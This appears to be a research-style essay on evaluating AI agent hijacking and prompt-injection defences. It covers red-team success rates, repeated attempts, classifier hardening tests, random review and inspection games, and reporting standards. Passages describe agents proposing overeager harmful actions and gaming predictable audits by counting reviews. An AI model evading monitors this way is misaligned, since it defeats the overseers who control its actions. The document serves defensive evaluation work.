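A standard set of attacks can understate how often an adversary would succeed. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent running on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AISI then developed new attacks for that model on a random subset of office tasks, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time on held-out tasks. The model is old, but the agent was the same in both tests, so the gap came from the choice of attacks.

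Trying the new attacks on held-out tasks also avoided selection bias, which can make the best of many attacks look more successful than it is. Suppose testers run 100 attacks ten times each, and every attack has a true success rate of 5%. In about 69% of such tests, at least one attack will succeed three or more times and so appear to have a success rate of at least 30%. To avoid this, testers should select the best attack on one set of runs and measure it on another.

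An upper bound on the miss rate has to come from the design of the system. If a fixed rule holds every deletion of production data until a person approves it, the text of an email can't change that, and the policy's worst-case miss rate for those deletions is zero. This is only true if the rule covers every route to a deletion, and the file edits in AmPermBench show that it is easy to miss one.

### Repeated attempts

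A low miss rate gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of getting through, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p* is 0.5%, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is about 5% after 10 attempts, 39% after 100, 50% after 139 and 92% after 500.

Real attempts are rarely independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overestimates the risk when some cases are much easier than others and the attacker keeps trying the same one. Suppose the average success rate is 0.5% because one case in 200 always gets through and the others never do. If the attacker tries one randomly chosen case 500 times, the chance of at least one success is 0.5%, compared with 92% if each attempt uses a different random case. More generally, when success rates vary between cases, the average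 chance of success from repeating a single case can't exceed the formula's prediction.

Published results show this pattern. CAISI tried five hijacking tasks 25 times each. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives results from a February 2026 system card for an agent that operates a graphical interface. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces figures for two newer models.

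| Model | Attempts | Success with one attempt | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 57% | nearly 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 4.7% | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 200 | 17.8% | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |

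Measured rates were below the prediction in every row but well above the rate for one attempt. For Opus 5, 15 attempts raised the risk tenfold.

The formula underestimates the risk when the attacker learns from failures. Suppose *p* starts at 0.5% and doubles after every 100 attempts. The chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is then 97%, compared with 78% if *p* stays at 0.5%. Attackers can also reuse whatever works, so a success against one organisation makes success more likely against others that use the same model or classifier.

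Evidence on how much attackers learn is mixed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Successes against each model increased roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants as a group did not become noticeably more effective. However, they could switch freely between models and scenarios, and the totals would not show the improvement of anyone who moved on after a success.

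A limit on retries lowers an attacker's chance of success. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row. If each failed attempt causes a block, an attacker with a 0.5% chance per attempt gets three attempts per session and succeeds in about 1.5% of sessions. The limit protects less against an agent that keeps proposing harmful alternatives. Auto mode misses 17% of real overeager actions, so if misses are independent, at least one of three such attempts would get through 43% of the time. A page that many agents read would also give an attacker new attempts in every session.

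### Apollo Research's synthetic attacks

Anthropic's August 2026 post on auto mode, which reported the study of 1,053 testers, also describes two adversarial tests by outside groups. In one, a two-week pilot, the UK AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and some recommendations. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public.

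Apollo then tested the new version on a held-out set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Across the shared and held-out sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The held-out set matters because a developer can always block the particular attacks it has been shown. The result on that set suggests the improvement was general. Anthropic doesn't give the rates for the held-out set alone, but if the old miss rate there was also 12%, the new one would be about 7.8% (6% + 1.8%), close to the combined figure.

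It also doesn't give the number of attacks. If there were 100, about six would have changed from missed to caught and two from caught to missed, and a split at least that favourable would occur by chance about 14% of the time. With 1,000 attacks, a split in the same proportion would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

The 2% matters more against an adversary than on average. Hardening opened some gaps while closing others, and an attacker needs only one, so the worst-case miss rate may not have changed. The post doesn't describe a new search for attacks designed to beat the strengthened classifier, which would be the natural next test. Anthropic warns that these attacks were built to find failures and that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

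### Trajectory Labs' 72 scenarios

Apollo's test measured the classifier. The other test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, measured the agent and its safeguards together, with success rates that depend on both:

attack success rate = chance that the agent attempts the harmful action × chance that the policy lets it through

Trajectory Labs used 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and ran each ten times. Outside a test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or a leak of sensitive data. Trajectory Labs compared auto mode with Auto-review, a similar setting in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and ran both products without these checks as well.

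| Model | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

(Anthropic describes the 0.09% as the average for its "latest models", presumably these three.)

If all 720 runs were independent, observing no successes would put the success rate below about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario share a cause, and counting each of the 72 scenarios as one case raises the upper bound to about 4%. That bound applies only to scenarios from the same source.

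The clean result is also weak evidence about auto mode, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. A rate of 0.09% corresponds to two successes in 2,160 runs, so auto mode had about two attacks to stop. A check that did nothing would still produce a clean result about one time in seven. The test is more informative about Codex, where the figures correspond to 137 successes without Auto-review and 42 with it. Auto-review therefore let through about 31% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

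The attacks had been optimized against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the four models tested, so all four faced attacks designed for a different model. This is even-handed in one sense, but it could still favor some models over others. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that, in the competition described above, attacks developed against more robust models often worked on less robust ones, but not the reverse. If the newer Claude models are more robust than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol is less so, we would expect roughly the results that Trajectory Labs found. The results don't show how any of the four would perform against attacks designed for it.

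GPT-5.6 Sol was probably more vulnerable to this set of attacks. The 42 successful attacks against it must have come from at least five scenarios. If it and a Claude model were equally vulnerable and their results differed in five scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol would do worse in all five about 3% of the time. The comparison doesn't cover every safeguard, because Trajectory Labs replaced both companies' browser extensions with its own integration. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the post.

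Willison (2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger later found an attack outside this test set that he says succeeds against auto mode 80% of the time. If that figure is right, the worst-case success rate for the version he tested was at least 80%. This doesn't contradict the clean result on 72 scenarios, because attacks outside a test set can succeed more often than those in it.

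### Random review and inspection games

An adversary who can predict which decisions go to a reviewer can confine an attack to the others. Random review prevents this. If a policy sends a random 2% of all decisions to a person, every decision has a 2% chance of review. In the invented example, this takes 2,000 reviews, the same as Policy B, but catches only about two of the 100 critical decisions. Its worst-case miss rate is 98%, compared with 100% for Policy B. Adding a random 2% of the decisions that Policy B leaves alone would require another 1,960 reviews and give every attack some chance of discovery.

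Inspection games are the branch of game theory that deals with this problem. An inspector with limited resources checks whether another party, the inspectee, obeys a rule, and the inspectee chooses whether and when to break it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the basic formula. If an auditor inspects *m* of *n* items in each of *c* rounds and recognises a fault with probability *d*, the chance of finding a given fault at least once is

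1 − (1 − *dm*/*n*)ᶜ

For example, an inspector who checks 8 of 20 items with *d* at 80% finds the fault 32% of the time in one round and 69% of the time in three. For an agent under random review, *m*/*n* is 2% and *c* is the number of harmful attempts.

| Harmful attempts | Perfect reviewers | Reviewers who recognise 50% | Reviewers who recognise 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 3% |
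| 50 | 64% | 39% | 13% |
| 150 | 95% | 78% | 34% |

(The 13.6% is the share of testers who refused the dangerous command in Anthropic's study.)

If reviewers see a random 2% of actions and recognize every attempt they see, an average of 49 attempts go ahead before they catch one. That may be acceptable if each attempt steals a small sum and the first discovery stops the rest. If a single action would destroy a database, random review has a 2% chance of stopping it, provided the system holds the action until the reviewer answers.

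Random review can still discourage people who have something to lose. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, considers an inspectee who gains *g* from an undetected violation and loses *s* if detected. If β is the chance of escaping detection, the expected payoff from a violation is *g*β − *s*(1 − β). Obeying the rule is better when this is negative, which requires

β < 1 ÷ (1 + *g*/*s*)

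At a detection rate of 2%, β is 98% and the penalty must be more than 49 times the gain. An employee who misuses an agent might face such a penalty, but an anonymous attacker faces none. It is also unclear what would count as a penalty for the agent itself.

Avenhaus applies similar reasoning to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Paying and dodging cost a passenger the same on average when the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine, so a fine of 20 times the fare would call for checking 5% of passengers. Munich's actual figures roughly fitted this rule, but the inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. One reason, according to Avenhaus, is that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) goes further and treats a predictable audit as equivalent to no audit when the agent is trying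 to game it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) likewise recommends auditing random samples as well as cases that show warning signs.

A fixed quota of reviews can become predictable even if its timing is random. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) covers the case of an inspector who has *m* inspections for *n* periods while the inspectee watches. If there is one inspection for 50 periods, the inspectee plans one violation, and the penalty equals the gain, the inspector's best strategy is to inspect with probability 1/51 in the first period, 1/50 in the second if the inspection is still unused, and so on. Even then, the inspectee can expect to keep 49/51 (96%) of the gain.

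Von Stengel shows that if the inspector instead commits publicly to this random schedule, the inspectee obeys as long as an inspection remains, but has no reason to obey afterwards. Similarly, an escalation team that stops after 40 reviews a day leaves the rest of the day unprotected, and an agent that has to wait during each review could count them. Giving each decision an independent 2% chance of review avoids this problem, although the daily workload will vary.

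*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) uses an inspection game to model an AI system that produces work and an auditor that checks it. When each responds to the other's incentives, a larger penalty for the AI system makes the auditor check less often, and the share of good work depends only on the auditor's own rewards. An organisation should therefore fix the review rate in advance instead of leaving it to reviewers, who relax when they see few problems.

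The rate should also be higher where a violator would gain more. Avenhaus notes that inspectors should focus on the most profitable violations, even though violators focus on them too. For example, an organisation could review all irreversible actions and a random 2% of the others. The random sample would also help estimate the miss rate on past decisions, as in the audits described earlier, but it would not predict what an attacker will try next.

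### Reporting an adversarial test

A stronger attacker can raise the success rate, so a percentage from an adversarial test means little without a description of the attacker. Published tests differ widely in which details of the attacker they include.

| Test | Designed for the system tested? | Attempts | Held-out material | Stated effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Successful attacks found before hardening | Not given | A second set of attacks | Two weeks |
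| Trajectory Labs | No | 72 scenarios × 10 | Scenarios unseen by Anthropic | Not given |
| CAISI's 2025 tests | Yes | 1 and 25 per attack | User tasks | Not given |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Yes, with live feedback | 271,588 | None during the competition | 464 people, three weeks, $40,000 in prizes |

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of attacker. A non-adaptive attacker uses a fixed attack without knowing the defence. An adaptive attacker can revise the attack over up to ten rounds, using the system's responses as feedback. A transfer attacker, as in Trajectory Labs' test, reuses material optimized against another agent. Only the adaptive setting tests whether a defence can withstand an attacker who studies it. The paper cites earlier work in which adaptive attacks defeated 12 defences in one study and all eight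 in another.

Participants in the competition saw the whole conversation before the attack and knew which action they had to cause, but they found only some of the possible attacks. A more skilled group with the same access might have succeeded more often. The results are therefore not an upper bound on the vulnerability of agents in a single turn, although Dziemian and colleagues describe them as one because of that access.

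The competition's overall success rate was 3.2% across all attempts, but 12.8% across the attempts that participants submitted for judging. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit, so the higher figure leaves out many attempts they already knew had failed. A report should state which total its success rate is based on, and give rates for one attempt and for several. It should also give the number of distinct scenarios, since that limits what a result with no successful attacks can establish.

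*Effort.* Success rates become less useful when skilled attackers nearly always succeed eventually, but time to the first success can still distinguish between systems. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to defeat the safeguards of two models released six months apart, for some kinds of malicious request. Competition results need particular care because a few skilled participants can account for many of the successes, although most models in the competition faced similar numbers of people, between 130 and 160 each.

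The final measurement should use attacks the developer has not seen. Otherwise, a fix that only recognises known examples could score well. Unseen attacks from the same testers may still reflect the same habits, so the strongest design would also run a new adaptive search against the hardened version and report the two results separately.

Averages across settings can hide the one an attacker would choose. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. In the graphical interface, 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. CAISI similarly recommends reporting each harmful task separately, because sending a harmless email and stealing a user's files should not count equally.

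A policy can also pass an adversarial test by blocking or escalating nearly everything. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol in which the attacker knows the policy. Evaluators report how often the policy misses an attack, how often it requires a person's approval and how much useful work the agent still completes. For an escalation policy, they should count approval requests during ordinary work as well as during attacks, so that readers can see how many reviews the organisation would have to pay for.
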